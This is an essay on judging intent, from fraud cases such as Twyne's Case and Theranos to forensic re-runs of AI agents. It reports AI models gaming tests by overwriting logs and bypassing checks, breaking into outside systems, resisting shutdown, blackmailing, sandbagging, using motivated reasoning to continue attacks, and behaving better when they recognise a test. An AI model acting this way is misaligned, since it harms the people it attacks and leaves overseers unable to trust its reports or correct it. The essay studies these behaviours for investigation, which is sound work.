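Prosecutors show what the accused knew, then point to conduct that would be hard to explain if someone with that knowledge were acting honestly. In a spying case the act itself is usually enough, because people rarely give secrets to the KGB by accident. Fraud is harder to prove because it depends on what the accused believed, and an honest founder may give investors the same wrong figure as a dishonest one.

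### What the law asks about the mind

American prosecutors often charge business fraud as wire fraud. The U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota (2019) told one jury that this crime requires a scheme to get money through important false statements, an intent to defraud, and the use of an interstate communication. It added that good faith is a complete defence. So someone who repeats a false claim that she sincerely believes has not committed wire fraud, however careless she was.

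A person can intend to defraud without wishing anyone harm. BrokeAndBroker, a legal blog, quotes a ruling that a jury can find intent to defraud without evidence that the defendant wanted the victims to lose money in the end. For example, a man who lies to get a loan means to deceive the lender even if he expects to repay it.

Courts let juries infer intent from circumstantial evidence, as a federal appeals court confirmed in a ruling reproduced in CounselStack's *United States v. Michael Feinberg*. People who hide a transaction usually expect somebody to object to it. A false explanation suggests that the true one would have been damaging. An error repeated ten times, always in one person's favour, looks less like chance than a single error does. Someone who benefits has a reason to lie, and a warning they ignored shows what they had been told. Each of these can also have an innocent explanation.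 For example, the subpostmasters who declared cash they did not have were concealing losses, but they had not stolen anything.

### Badges of fraud

English judges listed signs of fraudulent intent as early as 1601, in Twyne's Case. A man named Pierce owed £400 to Twyne and £200 to another creditor. When the other creditor sued, Pierce secretly signed over everything he owned, worth £300, to Twyne. But he kept the goods, sold some, and went on shearing the sheep and marking them as his own.

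Pierce owed Twyne the money, so the transfer could have been an ordinary repayment. The court concluded from the way the two men carried it out that it was a fraud on the other creditor. The transfer covered all of Pierce's property, even his clothes. He made it in secret, during a lawsuit, and kept using the goods, which Twyne was in effect holding for him. The deed also included a statement that the gift was honest, which the judges found suspicious because honest deeds did not normally include one. Lawyers came to call such signs "badges of fraud".

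The Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, a model law for American states, lists 11 signs, or "badges," for deciding whether a debtor meant to cheat creditors. Its drafters' commentary explains that no badge creates a presumption of fraud, and courts also weigh evidence against fraud. This is sensible because most people who give property to a relative are not hiding it from anyone.

### Choosing not to know

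A person can try to avoid guilty knowledge by deliberately not learning the facts. The US Supreme Court dealt with this in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil case about a deep fryer. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment* describes how Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied all but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then asked an American patent lawyer to confirm that it could sell its version, without telling him about the copying.

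The Court treated this as equivalent to knowing about SEB's patent. According to the court's summary on FindLaw, wilful blindness requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. This is stricter than recklessness, where someone knows of a risk and carries on regardless. Pentalpha met the test for wilful blindness because the lawyer could have warned the company only if he had known what to look for.

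Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that the Court had no good reason to accept it as a substitute. He was right that the two states of mind differ, but without a rule like the Court's, a careful wrongdoer could protect himself by instructing his staff never to tell him anything.

### What Elizabeth Holmes knew

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a Californian company that claimed to run fast and accurate blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. She told investors that its own device could run every conventional test, but Theranos used the device for only 12 types of test on patients and did most of its patient testing on other companies' machines. Her trial began in 2021 and depended heavily on whether she had meant to deceive people or had been too optimistic.

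In *United States' Opposition to Appellant's Motion for Release Pending Appeal*, prosecutors Hinds, Yelovich and Volkar (2023) contrast the appellant's claims with the trial evidence.

| What Holmes told business partners or investors | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Three drug companies had independently reported on the technology | Theranos wrote the reports, and Holmes added the companies' logos |
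| Theranos had earned over $200 million from the military and drug companies | It had never earned more than $10 million from both combined |
| Theranos would take in $140 million in 2014, a forecast from October of that year | It took in $150,000 |
| The US military was using the device on helicopters or the battlefield | The military had never got past initial testing |
| Theranos would be in 900 Walgreens pharmacies by 2015 | Two months earlier, Walgreens had refused to go beyond a few dozen unless Theranos drew far less blood from veins |

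The logos are particularly good evidence because Holmes had added them herself. She also admitted strengthening the reports' conclusions shortly before sending them to Walgreens. According to the London Review of Books' *Such a Positive Dream*, she testified that she had not meant anyone to think the drug companies had written or authorised the reports. But she had told Walgreens that the reports were "from" those companies. She also testified that investors had misunderstood her when she talked about what Theranos might do one day. That might explain the claims about the military, but not a false figure for past earnings.

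The other signs were also present in the Holmes case. *USA v. Holmes*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's 2025 ruling on the appeal, describes demonstrations in which visitors watched a Theranos device apparently test their blood. The device was running a program that tested nothing, while staff secretly put some of the samples through other companies' machines. Laboratory employees warned Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, that the device was unreliable, but the two dismissed the warnings or blamed something else. In November 2013, Balwani told Holmes that the company was down to $15 million and spending up to $2 million a week, so they badly needed investors. Courthouse News reports that prosecutor Kelly Volkar argued that the evidence was sufficient when taken together.

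### A divided verdict and the appeal

In January 2022 the jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three who invested in 2014. It could not agree on the charges involving three who invested in late 2013, and it acquitted her of the four remaining charges, which concerned patients. The judge sentenced her to 135 months in prison.

All three investors in the guilty verdicts had received specific false claims. According to Hinds and colleagues, two had received the reports with the logos, and the third had heard the claim about past earnings. The evidence about the 2013 investors was weaker. *Elizabeth Holmes Theranos Founder CEO and Convicted Felon* (2022), a presentation for the Idaho State Bar, suggests that Holmes's statements on a call with one group were ambiguous. It also suggests that Theranos had once tried to buy back another investor's shares, which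 would be odd if it were defrauding that investor.

The patient charges failed for a different reason. Juror Wayne Kaatz said in ABC News' *Juror speaks out after convicting Elizabeth Holmes* (2022) that the jury saw Holmes as "one step removed" from the patients. Criminal law professor Robert Weisberg said in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Bob Weisberg on Guilty Verdict for Theranos Founder Elizabeth Holmes* (2022) that patients had mostly relied on general advertising or second-hand claims. He added that it was unclear how much of their harm came from her statements. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, including the patient charges. He had run the laboratory, and the evidence tied him to inaccurate results and to the advertising.

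Kaatz also said the jurors thought Holmes sincerely believed in her technology. This is consistent with convicting her, because she could believe the device would work one day and still know that the drug companies had never endorsed it. An investigator who asks only whether someone "believed in" a project can easily miss this.

In February 2025 the appeal court upheld both defendants' convictions and sentences and an order to repay $452 million. It mainly considered whether the juries had heard evidence they should not have heard, and did not decide afresh whether Holmes had intended to defraud anyone. It found that some former employees had given opinions that should have gone through the checks for expert witnesses, but that this error was harmless because there was so much other evidence.

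Holmes also objected to a government inspection report that Theranos received in January 2016, after she had made the statements to investors. Nguyen accepted the report as evidence of her state of mind, because knowing about the laboratory's problems in 2016 made it more likely that she had known earlier. That inference would be weak on its own, since she could have learned of the problems after making the statements, but Holmes had conceded at trial that the report vindicated concerns two employees had raised with her in early 2014.

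The appeals court refused to rehear Elizabeth Holmes's case in May 2025, according to ABC7 News' *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition to have fraud conviction appeal* (2025). It amended its opinion that December but left the convictions in place, as a court *Appendix* (2026) shows. The US Supreme Court has also declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

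### When benefit is mistaken for dishonesty

Two British prosecutions show how courts can wrongly treat a suspicious fact as conclusive. Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo traded contracts whose value depended on Libor and Euribor, two benchmarks that were supposed to reflect what banks paid to borrow from one another. Banks submitted estimates every day, and prosecutors accused the two men of conspiring to influence those estimates. The barrister Andrew Haslam writes in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) that juries convicted Hayes on eight counts in 2015 and Palombo on one in 2019.

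At both trials, the judge told the jury that a submission was not genuine if it took any account of the bank's commercial interests. The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed the convictions in July 2025. *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025), by the barristers' chambers 5SAH, explains that the judges had treated a question of fact as a question of law, which kept the jury from considering a critical defence. If several rates were defensible, a submitter might have picked the one that suited his bank and still honestly believed it, and it was for the jury to decide whether he had.

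The ruling did not establish that the traders were honest. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the Court saw "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted both men. The prosecuting agency decided against a retrial.

### Weighing the signs with numbers

A calculation can help show how much each sign of intent matters, though juries don't make one. Suppose an AI agent overwrote a file showing that its code had failed. Based on similar incidents, an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the act was deliberate, a probability of about 5%. She then learns that the agent's report left out the overwriting, that the agent did the same in other runs, and that it received a passing mark as a result.

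For each fact, the investigator estimates how many times more common it is among deliberate acts than among innocent ones. If half of agents that deliberately overwrite a file omit this from their reports, and a tenth of those that do it accidentally also omit it, the ratio for concealment is 5. If the ratios for repetition and benefit are 4 and 2, multiplying starting odds of 1 to 20 by all three gives 1/20 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1 that the act was deliberate.

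| Assumption | Odds that the act was deliberate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three ratios hold | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The concealment has an innocent explanation, so its ratio is 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| Repetition adds little once she knows about the concealment, so its ratio is 1.5 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |
| All three ratios hold, but the starting odds are 1 to 200 | 0.2 to 1 | 17% |

The second row might apply if the company's report template asked only for final results, so that nearly every agent left out overwritten files. The omission would then point to a probable accident rather than a probable deliberate act. The third row matters because the ratios can be multiplied this way only if the signs are independent. If one faulty instruction caused both the omission and the repeated overwriting, the investigator would be counting it twice.

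A probability of 67% would meet the civil standard of "more likely than not", but it is far too low for a criminal conviction. The ratios here are invented. A real investigator would have to defend her ratios, which at least lets other people dispute them.

### Would the agent have acted anyway?

Computer scientists have tried to define intent so that it applies to a machine without assuming a humanlike mind. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, consider an agent that chooses the action it expects to have the best results by its own measure. To test whether the agent acted to bring about an outcome, they suppose the outcome would have happened whatever the agent did. If some other action would then have been at least as good by the agent's measure, the outcome was part of the reason it acted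 as it did.

Suppose an agent gains 10 from passing a task and loses 1 by altering a log. It can pass the automated scorer only by altering the log, which would also mislead any person who read the log.

| Situation | Value of altering the log | Value of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 9 | 0 |
| The agent will pass either way | 9 | 10 |
| The human reader will be misled either way | 9 | 0 |

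If the agent were guaranteed a pass, it would do better to leave the log alone, so it altered the log in order to pass. Guaranteeing that the human was misled would not change the agent's best choice, so misleading the human was a side effect. The evidence suggests something similar about the Hugging Face agents, which falsified entries to get past a scorer.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues develop a related definition of intention and use it to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. The inference is necessary because nobody can look up how much a model values passing a test.

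The definition leaves out some harms that the law can treat as intended. A man who blows up an airliner to collect insurance on its cargo might be glad if the passengers survived, so by this test he did not intend to kill them. English law lets a jury find that he did if their deaths were virtually certain and he knew it. Investigators of AI agents should also not excuse a harm just because the agent had no use for it. The Hugging Face agents presumably had no use for the harm they did in getting their information, but many of them knew they were out of bounds.

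The test also does not establish knowledge of wrongdoing. A thermostat nearly passes it, since it would not turn on the heating if the room were going to be warm anyway. An investigator needs separate evidence of that knowledge before calling an act misaligned.

### Doing without intent

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think the law should apply objective standards to AI instead of looking for intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), they argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depended on intention, companies might escape it by having a program do what an employee could not lawfully do. The law could, for example, require reasonable care or presume that an agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and organisations that build and use the program would be responsible for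 meeting those standards.

Courts have sometimes looked for a human mind behind the program instead. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered what a party had known when its trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. It looked at what the software's programmer had known. This approach works for software that follows its author's rules, but nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule telling an agent to attack Hugging Face.

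Ayres and Balkin's approach is persuasive as a proposal about liability. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, the company should not have to prove what the agent wanted before it can recover its losses. But a presumption of intent treats an agent that misread its permissions the same as one that disregarded them. The developer still has to find out which happened, because the two problems need different fixes.

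### Which signs work for AI agents?

Evidence of ignored warnings probably carries over best to AI investigations. Prosecutors had to show that Holmes received particular emails and heard particular complaints, while an authentic transcript contains every instruction the model was given. A model can still fail to use an instruction in a long input, so the evidence is much stronger if the model repeats the rule in its reasoning before breaking it, as some of the Hugging Face agents did.

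Concealment is harder to use as evidence of intent when the suspect is an AI agent. Agents routinely leave steps out of summaries, so an investigator has to know what an ordinary report would have included before treating an omission as concealment. Fraud law has long treated unusual insistence on one's honesty as a sign of fraud, but this sign is nearly useless here because models often assure users that they have checked everything, whether or not they have.

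A false explanation is also weaker evidence when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. Holmes could remember adding the logos, but a model questioned later may have no record of what it did and may produce a plausible guess. A false explanation suggests deceit only if the model had the true one available.

The wilful blindness test is useful for cases like that of Claude Mythos 5, which kept treating the internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real. This would meet the standard the Supreme Court applied to Pentalpha only if the model also thought the systems were probably real and took some step to avoid confirming it, such as skipping a check it would normally make. Otherwise, recklessness is the closer comparison.

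Repetition can be misleading evidence of intent. If a thousand copies of a model do the same harmful thing after receiving the same instructions, the cause is probably systematic, but it could be a shared misunderstanding. Horizon's duplicate transfers were repetitive too. Stronger evidence is an agent trying a different route to the same end after it meets an obstacle, as the Hugging Face agents did for days, because a simple fault would not usually adapt like that.

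Money and fear of punishment may mean little to an AI agent. The nearest thing to benefit is a better score, but nearly everything an agent does in a task, including honest work, is meant to improve its score.

The direction of an agent's errors can help show intent, since honest errors should sometimes count against the agent. But one-sided errors can also have an innocent explanation. An agent that rechecks its work whenever a test fails, and stops when the test passes, will correct the errors that hurt it and leave the ones that help. If an investigator finds 20 errors in a report and all of them favour the agent, she should check how it decided when to stop checking its work before inferring intent.

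## Can the event be run again to find out why the AI acted?

The event can often be run again if the developer still has the model and kept enough of the transcript and files to recreate the situation. An investigator can then repeat something close to the original event many times, vary the conditions, and count how often the AI acts the same way. This lets her measure some of the rates she would otherwise have to guess when weighing signs of intent. Investigators of people can't do this. They could not, for example, return the Germanwings co-pilot to the cockpit a hundred times, sometimes with the captain beside him, and count how often he selected an altitude of 100 feet.

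Model forensics means finding out why a model acted as it did, mainly by reading its reasoning and re-running the situation with changes. It aims to distinguish mistakes from misaligned acts, and the result may clear the model. The field is young, and its methods are fairly simple.

### How a re-run works

*Model Incrimination*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes a two-step procedure. Investigators read the chain of thought to collect possible explanations, then test them by changing the situation.

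Suppose an agent deleted a log after writing that the disk was nearly full. The investigator can treat the nearly full disk as a hypothesis about why the agent did it. The hypothesis predicts that the agent will usually leave the log alone when the disk has plenty of room. Because a model's output is partly random, she first re-runs the unchanged situation many times to measure how often the agent deletes the log. Then she frees up the disk, changes nothing else, and runs it the same number of times. If the transcript is long, she can restart it from different points to find where the deletion became likely.

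A small number of runs can easily mislead an investigator. If an agent does something in 13% of runs, there is about a one in four chance that it won't happen in any of ten runs. With 30 runs, the chance is under 2%.

The unchanged runs also show whether the original event was typical. Investigators hear about an incident because something went wrong, and it may have been an unlucky run. If the agent repeats the behaviour in only 5% of unchanged re-runs, almost any change will seem to prevent it. Luck can also make a model look better than it is. One of Anthropic's research models broke into outside systems during a test and stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the runs.

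Nobody can look up a model's true motive to check the answer, so *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments. The experiments need different weaknesses. For example, five rewordings of one confusing instruction may all produce the same result because all five are confusing.

AI systems can do much of this work. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an AI investigator that runs roughly 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour and tries to refute rival explanations as well as confirm its own. It first chooses a yes-or-no question about the behaviour, and a separate model then answers that question for each of 30 responses to every prompt. Keeping the question fixed makes the rates of yes answers comparable and prevents the investigator from redefining the misconduct after seeing the results.

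### Did Kimi K2 Thinking make a mistake or avoid the work?

Researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a small programming job. It had to add an automatic check for one kind of error to a code library, add a marker file, and save the changes. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model was supposed to fix all the errors before saving, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead, against its instructions.

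The model's chain of thought included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work and claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's. That suggested laziness, a tendency to choose whatever takes less effort. The rival explanation was that the model sincerely thought it should leave the errors alone.

If Kimi was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall steadily as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If it had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes say that the errors should stay when asked what somebody else ought to do in the same position, but it never did. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that Kimi was avoiding work and had not misread the instructions.

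They do not show that the model knew the user would object. To test that, the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would catch the shortcut. A model trying to hide the shortcut should choose a narrow review more often after taking it than after doing the job properly. Kimi never showed this pattern.

The missing cover-up is only weak evidence of innocence. The model may have recognised that it was being tested, or not realised that a narrow review would protect it. It may also have known that it was disobeying and been unwilling to hide it. *Model Incrimination* concludes that the laziness was real but leaves open whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes. A useful check would be to tell the model outright to hide a shortcut and then offer it the same choice of review. If it still didn't choose the narrow review,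 the test could not have detected concealment.

Models sometimes break rules openly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a test contradicted the rest of the task. Kimi K3 cheated to pass the test in 83 of 120 attempts, but in 70 of those it clearly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 and never explained the conflict. An investigator who looked only for concealment would have missed most of Kimi K3's cheating.

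### Why did Kimi K2.5 tell the investors?

A single act can also have several motives. In another experiment, researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client, a government security agency in Myanmar, was using the company's product to monitor ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed this to the investors without being asked.

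The researchers then removed possible reasons for the disclosure, separately and in combination.

| Change to the situation | Runs in which the model disclosed |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several motives removed together | about 3% |
| Legal review replaced with routine material | 0% |

Ethical concern had the largest effect of any single motive. Removing either the legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered the rate by only about 10 percentage points, and removing the risk to the company's interests made almost no difference.

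The separate reductions need not add up to the total. If either of two worries is enough to make a model speak up, removing one of them may change nothing, and an investigator who tests no further will wrongly conclude that the removed worry didn't matter. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but it reduced disclosure once the researchers had removed several other motives.

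The model's disclosures also depended on who would read the email. With the same facts in the files, it disclosed them in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If its main aim had been to stop the surveillance, the rates for the reporter and the regulator should have been among the highest. Whether the reader had money at stake seems to have influenced it more. The reason the model gave most often was not the one with the largest effect, so its own account would have been a poor guide to why it acted.

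It is hard to be sure what each change removed. Deleting the details of the surveillance makes the company look less cruel, but also like a safer investment, so part of the drop from 65% to 35% may come from reduced concern for investors. This is a good reason to test the same motive in more than one way.

### Alarming behaviour with ordinary causes

Several well-known examples of threatening AI behaviour looked much less threatening after researchers re-ran them. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had found that some models disabled a mechanism for shutting them down while they were solving maths problems. The instructions had not made clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, so what looked like self-preservation could have been an attempt to finish the task. When researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped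 resisting, even if they were also told that they would be wiped and replaced.

Other researchers re-ran a blackmail scenario and two versions of a test in which models seemed to be failing on purpose.

| Behaviour | What researchers changed | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 blackmails people when threatened with deletion | Removed a line telling it to consider what its situation meant for its goals | 86% | 18% |
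| DeepSeek R1 scores 50% or less in easy arithmetic after reading that a higher score would prevent its deployment | Rewrote the material so that it no longer seemed to ask for a low score | about 60% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 does the same in a similar test | Made similar changes | 31.6% | 0% |

The true explanation may be one that nobody would have guessed. In one test, testers planted fake defamatory stories about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, and the model then invented search results of its own. This looked like deception on the company's behalf, but Anthropic concluded that the model had mistaken the stories for a prompt injection and that its training had taught it to ignore such material.

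Not all of these explanations are benign. A model that still blackmails people in 18% of runs after a line is deleted from its prompt is dangerous, however much that line contributed. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests, which is better news than the discovery that one line of the prompt made it worse. A model that stops misbehaving after a clear instruction may have understood what was wanted all along and simply obeyed the clearer order, but the developer at least learns that a clear instruction works.

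The list is also a poor guide to how often alarming behaviour is harmless, because researchers collected many of these cases to show that it can be. Investigators should look for an ordinary cause first, as the Post Office should have done with Horizon, but they shouldn't assume they will find one.

### A re-run that counted against the model

Re-running the event made it less likely that Claude Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. AISI reported that the model pressed a software developer to approve malicious code, but that its reasoning described him as part of the exercise. If the model honestly believed this, better evidence that he was real should have stopped the attack.

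Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their earlier work with a summary, so the researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. Another program with no internet access supplied realistic responses to the model's commands, so nobody was at risk.

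The researchers ran each version 25 times. Even with all 16 additions of evidence about the victim, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, counting runs in which it only prepared the next step. When asked separately, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

The model's arguments were also one-sided. For example, it inferred that the developer was an AI agent because his project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated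 reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they had no access to training details that might have confirmed it.

Anthropic found much the same in its own incident involving Mythos 5, which stopped only after receiving unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that it wrongly assumed was part of its exercise, but it went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Opus 4.7 therefore seems to need clearer information about what it is allowed to do, whereas information was not enough for Mythos 5.

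In the AISI experiment's re-run, the developer really was simulated, so a model that said so was correct. This makes the exact rates less reliable, but it doesn't explain why the model behaved the same way in the original incident.

### What AISI learned by changing twelve factors

Most re-runs examine one event, but AISI has also looked for causes that recur across many situations. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces and collected more than 600,000 samples. Each workplace gave the AI a chance to do something the humans would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

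The researchers randomly varied 12 factors. They called six of them strategic because they should matter to an agent that misbehaves to achieve its goals.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid acts humans would disapprove of |
| Whether its goals conflict with the humans' goals | Instructions to act independently or consult humans |
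| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether humans will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Date on which the scenario is set |
| Whether its reasoning is supposedly private | Labels placed around its reasoning |

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* measured each factor by how much it multiplied the odds of misbehaviour. A conflict of goals multiplied them by roughly 1.5. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, the odds are 1 to 9, and a conflict of goals would raise them to 1.5 to 9, a rate of about 14%. Giving the model a stated goal had a similar effect, and the two together would raise the rate to about 20%. This calculation assumes that each factor has the same effect whatever the others are, which was not true of Kimi K2.5 and its investors.

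Strategic factors explained about half of the changes in behaviour overall, and between 30% and 70% for most individual models. The most influential non-strategic factors were the instructions about disapproved acts and about independence. More capable models did not respond more to strategic factors overall, though there was some evidence that they were more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and those of humans.

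UK AISI acknowledges that a different choice of factors might have produced a different split, so the even split doesn't mean that scheming explains half of what models do. The results also don't show why a conflict of goals matters. The model may be pursuing its own goal, or the conflict may just draw its attention to the opportunity. Investigators still have good reason to test incentives and instructions together, since testing only one would miss about half of the explanation.

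The factor study also addresses a bias that easily arises when misconduct is rare. In early versions of the scenarios, the models typically did nothing wrong, so the researchers had to modify the scenarios. Suppose a model faces replacement, and a researcher keeps adjusting the scenario until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat. The misbehaviour will probably decline because the researcher tuned everything else with the threat in place, so the decline would be little evidence of self-preservation. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of factors and models.

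### What the investigator may be unable to recreate

Outsiders may be unable to run the same version of the model, as METR's investigators were after the Hugging Face attack.

Even the developer may have trouble reproducing the outside services an agent used. A website may have changed since the incident, and nobody should let an agent attack a real company again to see whether it would. Investigators can have another model imitate the service, as AISI did, but the imitation may leave out the detail that prompted the act. Re-running the event also gets harder as the number of agents grows. To re-run one of the roughly 1,200 agents from the Hugging Face message boards, an investigator would have to replay the other agents' messages, which would stop making sense as soon as the re-run agent did something it hadn't done the first time.

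She also depends on readable reasoning to know what to change. Without it, few people would have thought to test whether Claude Opus 4.5 had mistaken news stories for an attack. Training can make that reasoning less informative. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, which scores a model's output during training. The error affected models including Claude Opus 4.6. Without readable reasoning, investigators could still change the situation and count the results, but they would largely be guessing what to change.

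### When the model recognises the re-run

As in other artificial tests, a model may behave better than usual in a re-run if it believes someone is testing its conduct. But if it believes only that its victims are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people.

AISI found both problems when it put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, and newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Recognising the test may therefore explain part or even most of the improvement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

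More realistic simulations help up to a point. In UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, three Claude models could not reliably tell genuine work by AISI staff from the same tasks re-run in a simulation. When asked, they could still tell tests of their conduct from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves looked like tests. A re-run of a real incident has some advantage because the task came from real use, although an incident that began as a test will still look like one.

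The same UK AISI project found no sabotage of safety research by the three models, but the institute cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success.

### When the act comes with an excuse

A capable model with something to hide might also act only where it had a plausible excuse. Suppose the agent that deleted its log did so in 20% of runs with a nearly full disk, and never when the disk had room. An honest agent would do this to free up space, but so would an agent that destroyed evidence only when it could blame the disk.

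The investigator should therefore leave the disk full and change something that would matter only to the guilty agent, such as what the log contains. An agent that just needs space has no reason to delete a record of its own errors rather than another log of the same size. If it deletes the record of its errors in 40 of 200 runs and the other log in 6 of 200, the full disk probably doesn't fully explain the deletions. She should then try a log of another agent's errors, because the model may treat any list of errors as clutter.

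## Is it worth questioning the suspect?

Questioning the suspect is worthwhile if investigators can check the answers against evidence the suspect did not supply. It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether the suspect is lying. People detect lies barely better than chance, and the polygraph is too inaccurate to find a few spies in a large workforce. An AI agent has no face or pulse to watch, but researchers can measure the activity inside the model while it answers. Lie detectors based on these measurements work fairly well on lies the model was told to tell, and much worse on lies it learned in training.

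### How well people detect lies

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) pooled experiments in which 24,483 people judged on the spot, without special training or equipment, whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they tended to believe people.

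Police officers are not much better than anyone else at spotting lies. They may be looking for the wrong signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, which is unfair to anyone who is nervous or inarticulate. But better advice about what to look for would probably help only a little, because liars give so little away. Most of the 158 possible signs that researchers have examined had no link to lying, and the others were generally weak. The NTSB was therefore right to rely on the movement of EgyptAir 990's controls rather than the calm pitch of the relief first officer's voice.

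### What the polygraph adds

A polygraph records bodily reactions, such as heart rate, while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 studies of its accuracy, most of them of low quality. The polygraph performed well above chance when examiners asked about a specific incident, such as whether someone had taken a file home, and the people tested had not learned how to beat it. Across 52 sets of laboratory data, the median accuracy index was 0.86, which means a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person about 86% of the time.

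Accuracy is almost certainly lower in real cases than in laboratory mock crimes. A truthful person who fears not being believed can react like a liar, and mock crimes leave out most of that fear.

Screening employees is harder still, because the examiner has no particular incident to ask about. The National Research Council calculated what would happen if an employer screened 10,000 people, 10 of them spies, using a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the research gives reason to expect.

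| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the first setting, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy, and at the second, most of the spies pass. As in any search for something very rare, a failed test is at best a reason to investigate further, and the Council advised agencies to use it that way. It also warned that agencies that trusted the polygraph too much might relax their other checks. The CIA made a similar mistake when it counted a passed polygraph in Ames's favour.

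The polygraph may still be useful for getting admissions, even if it is inaccurate, because people who believe it works may decide there is no point in lying. The US Energy Department later cut the number of employees it screened from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

### Letting the suspect speak first

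If liars show few signs of lying, an interviewer can try to elicit some. She can use a technique called strategic use of evidence, in which she withholds what she knows until the suspect has committed to an account.

Suppose a camera recorded a man entering an office shortly before a theft. If the interviewer starts by showing him the recording, he can say that he went in to borrow a stapler. She can instead ask him to describe his evening, then ask whether he went near the office, and show him the recording only after he has answered. A guilty man may well leave the visit out or deny it, which an innocent man has little reason to do.

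In a Swedish experiment published in 2006, 82 police trainees questioned people who had either committed a mock crime or done nothing wrong. Trainees who had learned the technique judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for those who had not. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when questioned by the trainees who had learned it, which gave those trainees a better basis for judgment than demeanour.

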